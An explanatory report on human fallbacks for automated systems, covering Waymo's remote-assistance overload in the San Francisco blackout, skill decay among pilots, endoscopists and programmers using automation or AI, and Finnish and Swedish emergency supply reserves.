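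## Remote human helpers for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

The Ukrainian companies had enough crews to reach all their lost substations in one evening. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities, ran short of remote staff on the evening of 20 December 2025, after a substation fire had cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The cars could still drive and contact the staff, but so many asked for help at dark traffic lights that the staff could not keep up.

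### What the remote staff do

When the software driving a Waymo car cannot decide what to do, it sends a question to a remote assistant, whose advice it can accept or reject. Assistants do not steer, and they do not watch cars that have not sent a question. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. They worked from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only a response team in the United States could move a stopped car (The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)).

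On most days one remote assistant can back up many cars, because few of them need help at the same time. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but in some cases a car would also ask an assistant to confirm that it could go. The company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and kept it as the fleet grew.

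### How the evening went

Waymo (2026), the company's answers to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, gives the most precise account. Some traffic lights went out as early as noon, and the cars coped for about five hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to remote helpers rose well above normal. The helpers took longer to respond, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

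Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the blacked-out area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo argues this total includes ordinary traffic delays. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and other accounts report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure appears to count each stop as a separate car. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so at least three-quarters of the crossings involved no long wait.

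At least three badly placed Waymo cars still hindered emergency services, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city struggled to reach Waymo to get the cars moved. Its emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city's elected supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed the hotline. The blackout had therefore overloaded both the staff who helped the cars and the staff who helped first responders.

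The mayor, Daniel Lurie, had better luck. At 5.46 p.m. he texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck, and he kept sending locations for three hours, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Personal contacts are a useful last resort, but a mayor can't relay the position of every stopped car, and a night-shift dispatcher may not have the chief executive's number.

### A queue with invented numbers

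An example with invented numbers shows how a backup that works well every day can collapse within minutes. Suppose a company has 600 cars in a city and 15 remote assistants. On an ordinary evening, each car needs help about once an hour, and each answer takes one minute. About ten requests arrive every minute, and the assistants could answer 15. If the requests are unrelated, the standard formula for queues implies that nine cars in ten get an answer at once and the rest wait an average of 12 seconds.

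Then the traffic lights go out, and each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. About 60 requests arrive in the first minute, but the assistants can still answer only 15. After ten minutes, nearly half the fleet is standing still. The queue eventually stops growing, only because waiting cars send no new requests. At 15 answers a minute, the assistants need 40 minutes to answer all 600 cars once. Each car spends ten of those minutes driving and 30 stationary, so about 450 cars are then standing still at any moment.

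The company could hire more people or program the cars to ask less often.

| Situation | Assistants | Driving time between requests | Average wait for an assistant | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 15 | 60 minutes | About 1 second | About 10 |
| Blackout | 15 | 10 minutes | 29 minutes | About 450 |
| Blackout with more staff | 65 | 10 minutes | About 1 second | About 55 |
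| Blackout with fewer requests | 15 | 60 minutes | About 1 second | About 10 |

A company would rather not employ the 50 extra assistants, because they would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary evening. Reducing the number of requests costs much less, but it also means fewer human checks.

Waymo's cars did not all request help at every light, which made the real queue milder, but other things could have made it worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out soon after the blackout that some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. If an assistant helps the second car in a line before the first, the second car still can't move. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that the industry sorts and assigns requests badly once they exceed its capacity, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.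 Waymo later told the supervisors that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, which suggests that he was at least partly right.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as cars began having trouble. The example supports him, since most of the damage occurs in the first 15 minutes and Waymo took almost an hour to act. But a suspension stops only new rides. Cars already on the road must still reach a parking place or a depot, and some will meet more dark traffic signals on the way.

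The queue did so much harm because the cars waited in the road. Smith has argued for four years that the engineering standard for automated vehicles should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. If every car had pulled over before waiting, riders would have been late, but the ambulance could have got past.

### Who moved the cars, and who paid

More than 96% of the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to move the rest. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and that it knew of two more that first responders had moved. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that city responders had moved many of the stalled cars, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's count of two includes only the cases it heard about, so it is probably too low, though the city has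 not published its own count.

Police officers and other drivers also helped, without touching the stopped taxis. The police directed traffic at dark intersections, which they would have had to do anyway, but with taxis in the way. Drivers steered around the taxis, and one Mission District resident told Fortune that his Uber driver had to swerve through five Waymos to pick him up.

Carroll said her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance" for the company and that this could delay help for people whose lives are in danger. Smith wrote that first responders in San Francisco and Austin were "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. Nobody has estimated what that work costs. The work also continues when there is no blackout. Since 2024 the city's transport staff have had a special category for driverless car incidents, and their calls to Waymo to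 resolve them have averaged about 20 minutes, according to Futurism's *Beta Tested*.

Waymo therefore saved money by employing few assistants, and the city bore much of the burden when there were too few, which weakens the company's incentive to employ more. Robotaxis may still be worth that burden, since Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but safety on ordinary days is weak evidence of how much help the fleet will need in an emergency. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that the company's support was adequate day to day but not for disasters.

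### Fewer requests, and some more people

Waymo's main changes reduce the need for human help. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there hesitate less at dark signals. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). One person marking the map can replace thousands of separate confirmations. An alert now also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly rise.

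Waymo has been less specific about staffing. It told the supervisors that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training, improved its staffing for major incidents, and could increase the supply of remote assistants when demand rises. But it did not say how many staff it had added and declined to give its ratio of assistants to cars. The 70 assistants it reported in February serve every city, so they could not all have attended to San Francisco. Even if they had, each would have been responsible for about 12 of the 829 cars.

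The new instruction covers a problem that Waymo has already met. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when cars might also face rubble, closed streets and crowds on the road. The blackout map would not help with those hazards, so the cars would again need human helpers. They might not be able to reach them, because the earthquake could also bring down the mobile network. Smith similarly noted that the cars would have had no assistance if the blackout had cut off all wireless communication.

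A 2024 California law, AB 1777, and new rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) require driverless-car companies to have a person answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), city officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and a company must pass the order on to its fleet within two minutes. Companies must also give first responders access to a manual override for the cars. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

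The 30-second rule requires Waymo to keep enough people on the hotline, even during a surge. The DMV's summary lists no similar limit on how long a car may wait for an assistant, although that delay started the trouble. The DMV can now restrict the size of a fleet, and it could use that power to keep the number of cars in proportion to the staff who assist them.

To do so, it would need to know how often cars ask for help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, and all refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that rate, outsiders cannot apply the hypothetical example's calculation to a real fleet.

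### When the car does not ask

In May 2026 Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways in the San Francisco area. The company stopped its freeway rides, changed the software and resumed the rides in late July and early August (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). In early November three of its cars entered another active closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Within days a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars weaving across the lanes to slow traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

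On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the earlier corrections had not been enough, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars still serve city streets, but riders can no longer take them to San Francisco's airport.

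During the blackout, Waymo's cars sent more requests for help at dark traffic signals than its staff could handle. In the freeway incidents, by contrast, cars drove on where they should have stopped. Remote assistants respond to requests and do not watch the road, so they cannot prevent a mistake when the software does not flag uncertainty. If Waymo made its cars request help more often, assistants would catch more mistakes and leave fewer to highway patrol officers, but the queue would be longer in the next emergency.

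Remote assistants can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

For now, Waymo tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). This solves both problems, since each specialist sees the road without waiting for a request and has no queue. But it also removes most of the savings from driverless cars, so it can't be a permanent solution for a large fleet.

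### Human approval of other AI systems

Of the cases so far, this one applies most directly to other AI systems, because an AI did the main work and people were its fallback. Many companies plan to let AI agents do routine work and pass doubtful cases to staff. They will be tempted to employ only enough people for the average number of these cases. But copies of the same model are likely to have trouble with the same cases, so a new type of invoice or a change in the law could make thousands of agents request approval on the same morning.

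The harm caused by the queue depends on the agent's task. An agent that processes invoices can pause for a day with little harm, but pausing one that controls a pump or a power line may be as dangerous as leaving a taxi stopped in front of a fire station. Office staff are also tempted, as Waymo's assistants may have been that evening, to clear the queue quickly by approving requests without reading them. Managers would see short waiting times and might conclude that the oversight was working.

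A company could test for this before an emergency. On a quiet day, it could send its staff a burst of several hundred simulated requests, including some they should refuse, and record how long they took to answer and how many of the bad requests they approved.

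## Pilots and doctors who lose practice

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from cars every day, so in the San Francisco blackout they were short of time rather than skill. Other human fallbacks take over only when an automated system fails, perhaps once in several years. Between failures, the automation does the work that used to keep them in practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which takes away the operators' easy, routine work and leaves them the rare, difficult moments.

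An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators can lose this skill after years of watching an automated plant, because physical skills deteriorate without use. When they take over, they may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last action was a mistake. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong.

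Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that. Watching the controls is poor preparation, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

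Bainbridge suspected that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. This spending could offset some of the savings on skilled labour that companies expect from automation.

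### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Bainbridge did not measure how much skill people lose, but later researchers tried to. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. On average the pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours, 623 of them in the past year. All had learned early on to fly by hand. Only two still sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to steer) switched off.

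The pilots flew several stages of a flight with different amounts of automation, and they had kept most of their manual flying skill. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10 of 96 cases when flying by hand, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, but this difference could be due to chance. They had more trouble holding their speed when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, straying by more than 10 knots in 14 of 64 cases.

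The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which normally guides the aircraft from one point on its route to the next. None of the pilots still practised navigating by radio beacons alone, and only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Almost all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, three descended too low, and six then flew the wrong heading.

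In another test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they often did not check the faulty instrument against others. When the researchers blocked the airspeed readings, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until a stall warning went off, which meant the wings were close to losing lift. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

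A similar fault had led to a disaster five years earlier, on 1 June 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. The French investigators' final report listed several causes, including that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. On that account, part of the problem was that the pilots had never learned a skill they needed, because the autopilot normally flew the aircraft at that height.

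Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show how much worse anyone had become. In an earlier experiment, published in 1971, researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

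Pilots might keep these thinking skills by following what the computer does. During the simulated flights, an experimenter asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This could mean that inattentive supervision weakens these skills, as Casner and colleagues suggest, but some pilots may be less attentive in every situation.

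Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than those who had not, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults.

### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on what happens to trained skills when people stop using them. People tested immediately after training had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, people performed 1.4 standard deviations worse on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person was doing worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

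People lost more skill at thinking tasks than at physical ones, as in the cockpit experiments, and lost more accuracy than speed. Earlier reviews had found that the best protection is overlearning, or continuing to practise after becoming competent. Most of these results came from laboratories, where tasks are often simpler than in real jobs.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a larger review of 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It estimates that without practice, people lose half of their improvement from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. The table uses these figures to give a rough schedule for refresher training, assuming a steady rate of loss.

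| Share of the improvement people can afford to lose | Refresher needed, for accuracy | Refresher needed, for speed |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | Every 5 to 6 weeks | Every 11 weeks |
| A quarter | Every 3 months | Every 6 to 7 months |
| Half | Every 6 to 7 months | Every 13 months |

At that rate, people who practise once a year would lose most of their gains in accuracy before the next session. Skills may not fade so regularly in real workplaces. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results, found a moderate loss overall but no clear linear relationship with how long skills went unused. An organisation could start with the table and adjust its practice schedule after testing its staff.

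### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Unlike the people in those studies, doctors who use AI still do much of the job every day. Colonoscopy is one of the few areas where researchers have measured what happens to these doctors' unaided skill. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates go with better cancer prevention.

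*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares how 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software in late 2021. The doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They still did some examinations without AI in the later period because the centres were taking part in a trial in which the date of the examination decided whether the AI was on.

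The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have been missing less dangerous growths.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that data from three-month periods in a single country cannot rule out seasonal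 changes or an existing trend.

With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had the software. Either they had lost enough skill to cancel out the software's help, or something else reduced detection that winter.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in a letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues. They argued that when software reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This division of work is sensible until the software stops, so they said hospitals must also preserve the skills that doctors would need then. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

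*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at three Norwegian clinics. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors did significantly worse after they stopped using AI.

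| Doctors | Found something without AI, before using it | Found something without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors could recover their skills once they stop using AI. Their study also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it could not show whether doctors had started missing smaller ones. The Polish comparison is closer to an AI outage, which would remove the software while doctors were used to having it.

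Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection over three years at one centre where half the rooms had AI. But doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team acknowledges that studies of this question differ too much to settle it.

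The evidence so far suggests that experienced doctors who examine patients daily do not lose most of their skill within a few months of using AI. A moderate loss remains possible, and it would matter if an outage affected many hospitals at once.

### People who learn with AI from the start

The Polish doctors and the 747 pilots learned their work without much help from automation. People who start with AI may never acquire the skill they would need as a fallback. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a library (a set of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that could write the entire solution.

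All of them then took a quiz about the library without AI. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the rest, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people would need to supervise an AI programmer. The AI users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

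How participants used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. Average quiz scores were between 65% and 86% in the three groups that kept thinking, for example by asking for explanations, and between 24% and 39% in the other three. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated learners may have chosen the better methods. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what participants would remember months later.

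Other trials point both ways. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them:

- About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an AI tutor solved 48% more practice problems than those without, but did 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not produce a detectable loss.
- In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate results but made later unaided work worse, mostly among people who asked for solutions.
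- In a supervised trial with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain lasted a week.
- Among 120 learners, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than the others in a surprise test 45 days later.

Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is weakening skills across the population. The trials are small, and the companies that record millions of AI conversations do not test what their users can do alone. Employers can still act on the pattern in the trials. A trainee who gets hints and has to attempt the task is more likely to be able to take over when the AI fails than one who gets finished answers.

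### Which losses training can repair

Refresher training works best when people once had a skill and stopped using it. They usually need refreshers every few months for tasks that involve judgement, such as diagnosing a fault, and less often for well-practised physical tasks, such as closing a breaker. The training also needs to vary, because the pilots' results suggest that rehearsing the same failure every year may prepare people for that failure and little else.

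A refresher cannot restore a skill that somebody never learned. The Air France crew needed initial training in flying by hand at high altitude, and Irish hospital staff who had never used paper charts needed to be taught how. New staff should practise without AI until they are well past basic competence, because the extra practice slows later loss of skill. In a second letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommended regular sessions without AI for trainee endoscopists and structured tests of their competence. This costs more than a refresher because trainees work more slowly and need experienced supervisors.

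Training existing staff cannot replace people an organisation no longer employs. Suppose AI lets an insurer handle its claims with 50 people instead of 100. If the AI fails, the remaining 50 can do at most half the work. If they also work at four-fifths of their former speed, they can do 40% of it. The insurer would need to keep some spare staff, have an agreement to borrow people from elsewhere, or decide in advance which claims can wait.

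Replacing lost experts takes years. The Norwegian researchers classed doctors as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. A trainee who did five a week for 45 weeks a year would need more than four years to get there. Fan also cites studies that found that junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI. If this continues, those firms will have fewer experienced people later, even if they train their present staff perfectly. This loss of expertise is one route to the gradual disempowerment that some researchers fear.

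### Rules and drills for working without AI

Aviation regulators already limit how long pilots can go without practice. In the United States, a pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thinking. These limits reflect the finding that thinking skills fade first.

But the limits count only time away from flying altogether, not time away from flying by hand. The 747 pilots flew hundreds of hours a year, yet none practised navigating by radio beacons alone. Many airlines let pilots switch off the automation occasionally to maintain their skills, and in 2013 the American regulator encouraged more hand flying but did not require it. A similar rule for AI would be more useful if it counted hours worked without the AI, since a doctor can examine patients every day without ever searching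 unaided.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator if managers reject that idea. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. They also call for hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that looks only at its overall results could miss a decline in its doctors' unaided skill because the software compensates for it.

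Some writers on AI safety propose that critical organisations use drills to prove that they can run without AI for a set time, such as 72 hours, while staying within agreed limits on safety and quality. Useful measures would include how long staff take to bring the process under stable control, how many errors they make, and how many of them have taken part in a drill.

A 72-hour drill covers nine eight-hour shifts, so managers cannot rely on one well-prepared team on a quiet afternoon. It would include night staff, handovers and the work that piles up. It would still be much shorter than the weeks Irish hospitals spent working on paper, and nobody has shown that 72 hours is the right length for every service. A hospital preparing to lose a note-taking tool could probably manage with a shorter drill than a chemical plant preparing to lose the AI system that chooses its settings.

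Holding the drill once a year would test the skill well but do little to maintain it, because a typical worker might take part in three shifts and then not practise for 12 months. Short sessions every few weeks would maintain it better, and the yearly drill could show whether they were working.

Doctors who practise without AI can harm patients it would have helped. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of examinations with AI, against 31.9% before they had it. If these doctors examined 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients without AI, they might miss polyps in about four more patients than they would with it. The clinic could reduce this risk by having a colleague watch the AI's output out of the doctor's sight and point out missed polyps before the examination ended. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it,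 so their patients would probably lose little.

Drills cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general ways of solving problems rather than responses to particular faults. She also argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. An AI system that acts that fast would need a separate automatic cut-off, because trained staff could not take over in time.

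## Emergency reserves in Finland and Sweden

At the end of the Cold War, Finland and Sweden both had stores of food and fuel, and plans to keep industry running if war cut off their imports. Finland kept this system. Swedish governments chose to dismantle most of theirs within about ten years, for reasons that seemed sensible at the time, and Sweden has been rebuilding it since 2015.

### How the Cold War system worked

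Sweden ran short of supplies in the First World War and began planning for a blockade in the 1920s. By the 1950s it had large stores of food, oil products and cash. Ericson's article *Försörjningsberedskap*, in a Swedish law journal, describes how officials estimated what the country would need in a blockade and how reliable the supply of each product had to be. For important products, they asked companies how much they could promise to deliver. Where a promise fell short, officials either paid for improvements or knowingly accepted the risk. Officials and the company then signed a plan covering production targets and key staff, which they usually revised every three to five years.

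About 11,000 companies had this status in 1995. Most paid their own costs but received benefits in return, such as priority for repairs and exemptions that let staff stay in their jobs during a war. The state also signed contracts with a few especially important companies, which agreed to hold stocks or keep production lines available. A 1982 law obliges companies to take part in the planning and give officials information.

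Sweden always planned to supplement its stores with changes in farming and diet. According to the Swedish Board of Agriculture's 2024 report *En robust livsmedelsförsörjning i kris och krig*, planners tried to limit storage because it was expensive. In a long blockade, farmers would have switched to crops that needed less nitrogen fertiliser, and people would have eaten a plainer diet. The state kept enough farm supplies for one growing season, and it stored bread grain, sugar, fat and dried yeast mainly for the north of the country.

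Finland had a National Board of Economic Defence from the 1950s. A new National Emergency Supply Agency took over as the board's secretariat on 1 January 1993, according to *1990s*, a page on the agency's history. Sweden was about to scale back its own emergency reserves.

### How Sweden gave up its reserves

Sweden joined the European Union in 1995. The government argued that closer ties with Europe would make imports more secure in a crisis, so the country could store much less. The government soon proposed further savings. Officials had disposed of nearly all the farm supplies by 1997 and the food by 2001, according to Jordbruksverket.

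Hägglund (2020), in *Rebuilding Sweden's crisis preparedness*, a paper for a Finnish research institute, dates the end of Sweden's emergency stores to 2004, perhaps because she also counts medicine and oil. Sweden sold some of the goods, gave some away and destroyed the rest. It burned 7.3 million protective masks and cut its field hospitals from about 50 to two. In 2009 it decided to end the monopoly of the state pharmacy company, which had supplied medicine to the whole country, and nobody took over that national role.

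Closing a warehouse saves money every year, while the harm appears only in a crisis that may be decades away. Swedish planners had also judged an attack unlikely for at least the next ten years. They were right, but a pandemic can occur without any military threat.

### What Finland kept

Finland joined the EU on the same day as Sweden and kept its emergency reserves. The state owns some, and the law requires companies to hold others. A 1994 act covers imported fuels, according to the IEA's *Finland's legislation on oil security*. Finland imports 80% of its medicine, and in 2020 its compulsory stocks held three to twelve months' supply of around 1,400 medicines, as Hägglund reports.

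Finland raised its grain reserve from six months' consumption to nine after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and finished buying in March 2023 (National Emergency Supply Agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023)). If a bad harvest and lost imports halved the supply, the reserve would cover the shortfall for 18 months.

In April 2026, while war in Iran was disrupting shipping, Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) reported no fuel shortage and at least five months' worth in stock. This was only a mild test of the reserves, because Finland's crude oil comes from the North Sea and its refinery can make more fuel than the country uses. The agency was less confident about fertiliser, which Finland needs to keep growing its own grain.

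The grain stores stay fresh because they are part of ordinary trade. Companies sell the old grain to customers and replace it with new grain as quickly as their contracts require.

A small fee on energy pays for Finland's system and goes into a fund outside the state budget. Under the older rates in the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances*, a driver paid about 34 cents on 50 litres of petrol. The fee brought in €42.5 million a year before a recent reform, according to the agency's *Funding and legislation*.

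Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency had around 50 employees in 2020, when its Swedish counterpart had about 1,000. Much of the work happens in "pools", standing committees in which companies and officials from one industry plan together. The pools for shipping and air transport are both 20 years old. Companies take part voluntarily, and many would like more exercises, according to the agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*. In a newer project, the agency and grocery chains are working out how to keep a network of shops and petrol stations open in a crisis, and they are testing the solutions in one region in 2026.

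### The spring of 2020

When Covid-19 arrived, Finland opened its emergency stores and sent out protective equipment. Many of the masks were a decade old, and some were in poor condition, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. The agency responsible for the stores then agreed to pay €5 million for masks from China, in a deal with Finnish business people that it would not normally have handled itself. The purchase failed, and the head of the agency lost his job over it.

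The masks probably aged because nobody used them in normal years. Hospitals could have used up the oldest ones and replaced them, as grain companies do. If masks last five years, hospitals would need to use a fifth of the reserve every year. But even a fresh reserve may not last long in an epidemic. A year's ordinary supply will run out in about five weeks if hospitals need ten times as many masks as usual.

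Sweden had a worse starting point. Each of its 21 regions managed its own medical supplies, with no national coordination. The country had counted on its European partners, but France and Germany stopped exporting certain equipment for treating and preventing Covid-19 to keep it for their own use. Hägglund writes that Sweden had not prepared for EU countries to do this. The government's Covid commission later found that Sweden's pandemic preparedness had been inadequate.

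Covid-19 deaths per person were far higher in Sweden than in Finland in 2020, but the two governments also imposed very different restrictions, so the death rates do not show how much the Finnish stores helped. The stores were useful in a limited way, because they gave hospitals some equipment while the government looked for more.

### When a second source does not help

In 1969 the American political scientist Martin Landau argued against the common view among administrators that duplication is waste. Every organisation makes mistakes, so if only one agency can do a job, the government fails at that job whenever the agency does. A second agency is a safeguard if it fails for different reasons. Landau's argument applies to separate courts and separate election counts as well as supply agencies.

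Sweden's 21 regions were not backups for each other, although they may look like this kind of duplication. Each bought supplies for its own population, and none was responsible for supplying the others. A law in force since January 2026 lets the government order regions and municipalities to help one another in a catastrophe. Such orders would bring the regions closer to what Landau had in mind, provided that at least one still has supplies to spare.

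The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra protection can make an organisation less safe. His main example was hiring more guards for nuclear sites. Any new guard might secretly help an attacker, guards may be less watchful when others are on duty, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. Finland and Sweden have had versions of all three problems.

Sweden could buy from several European countries, and in normal times the failure of one supplier would have mattered little. During the pandemic, those countries all needed masks in the same weeks, so having many suppliers was hardly better than having one.

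In Finland, government agencies sometimes set aside no money even for critical functions, so the emergency fund paid instead (National Audit Office of Finland, *Funding base for security of supply*, 2025). For example, it covered the salaries of officials at the National Cyber Security Centre. Such spending may be worthwhile, but it leaves less for the stores, and agencies that expect the fund to pay have little reason to budget for emergencies.

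Sweden's disposal of its emergency stores after joining the EU resembles the greater risk-taking that Sagan feared. The government gave up one safeguard because it believed it had gained another. Lower defence spending and a calmer Europe also contributed to the closures, and Sweden might have closed many of the stores even if it had not joined.

In September 2026 the Nordic countries agreed a joint declaration on emergency supplies, according to the Swedish government's statement *Nordisk deklaration om försörjningsberedskap undertecknad* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). Neighbours can help each other after a local flood or a failed harvest. But each country might be tempted to count the others' stores as part of its own, and if they all did, a blockade of the Baltic Sea would leave them all short.

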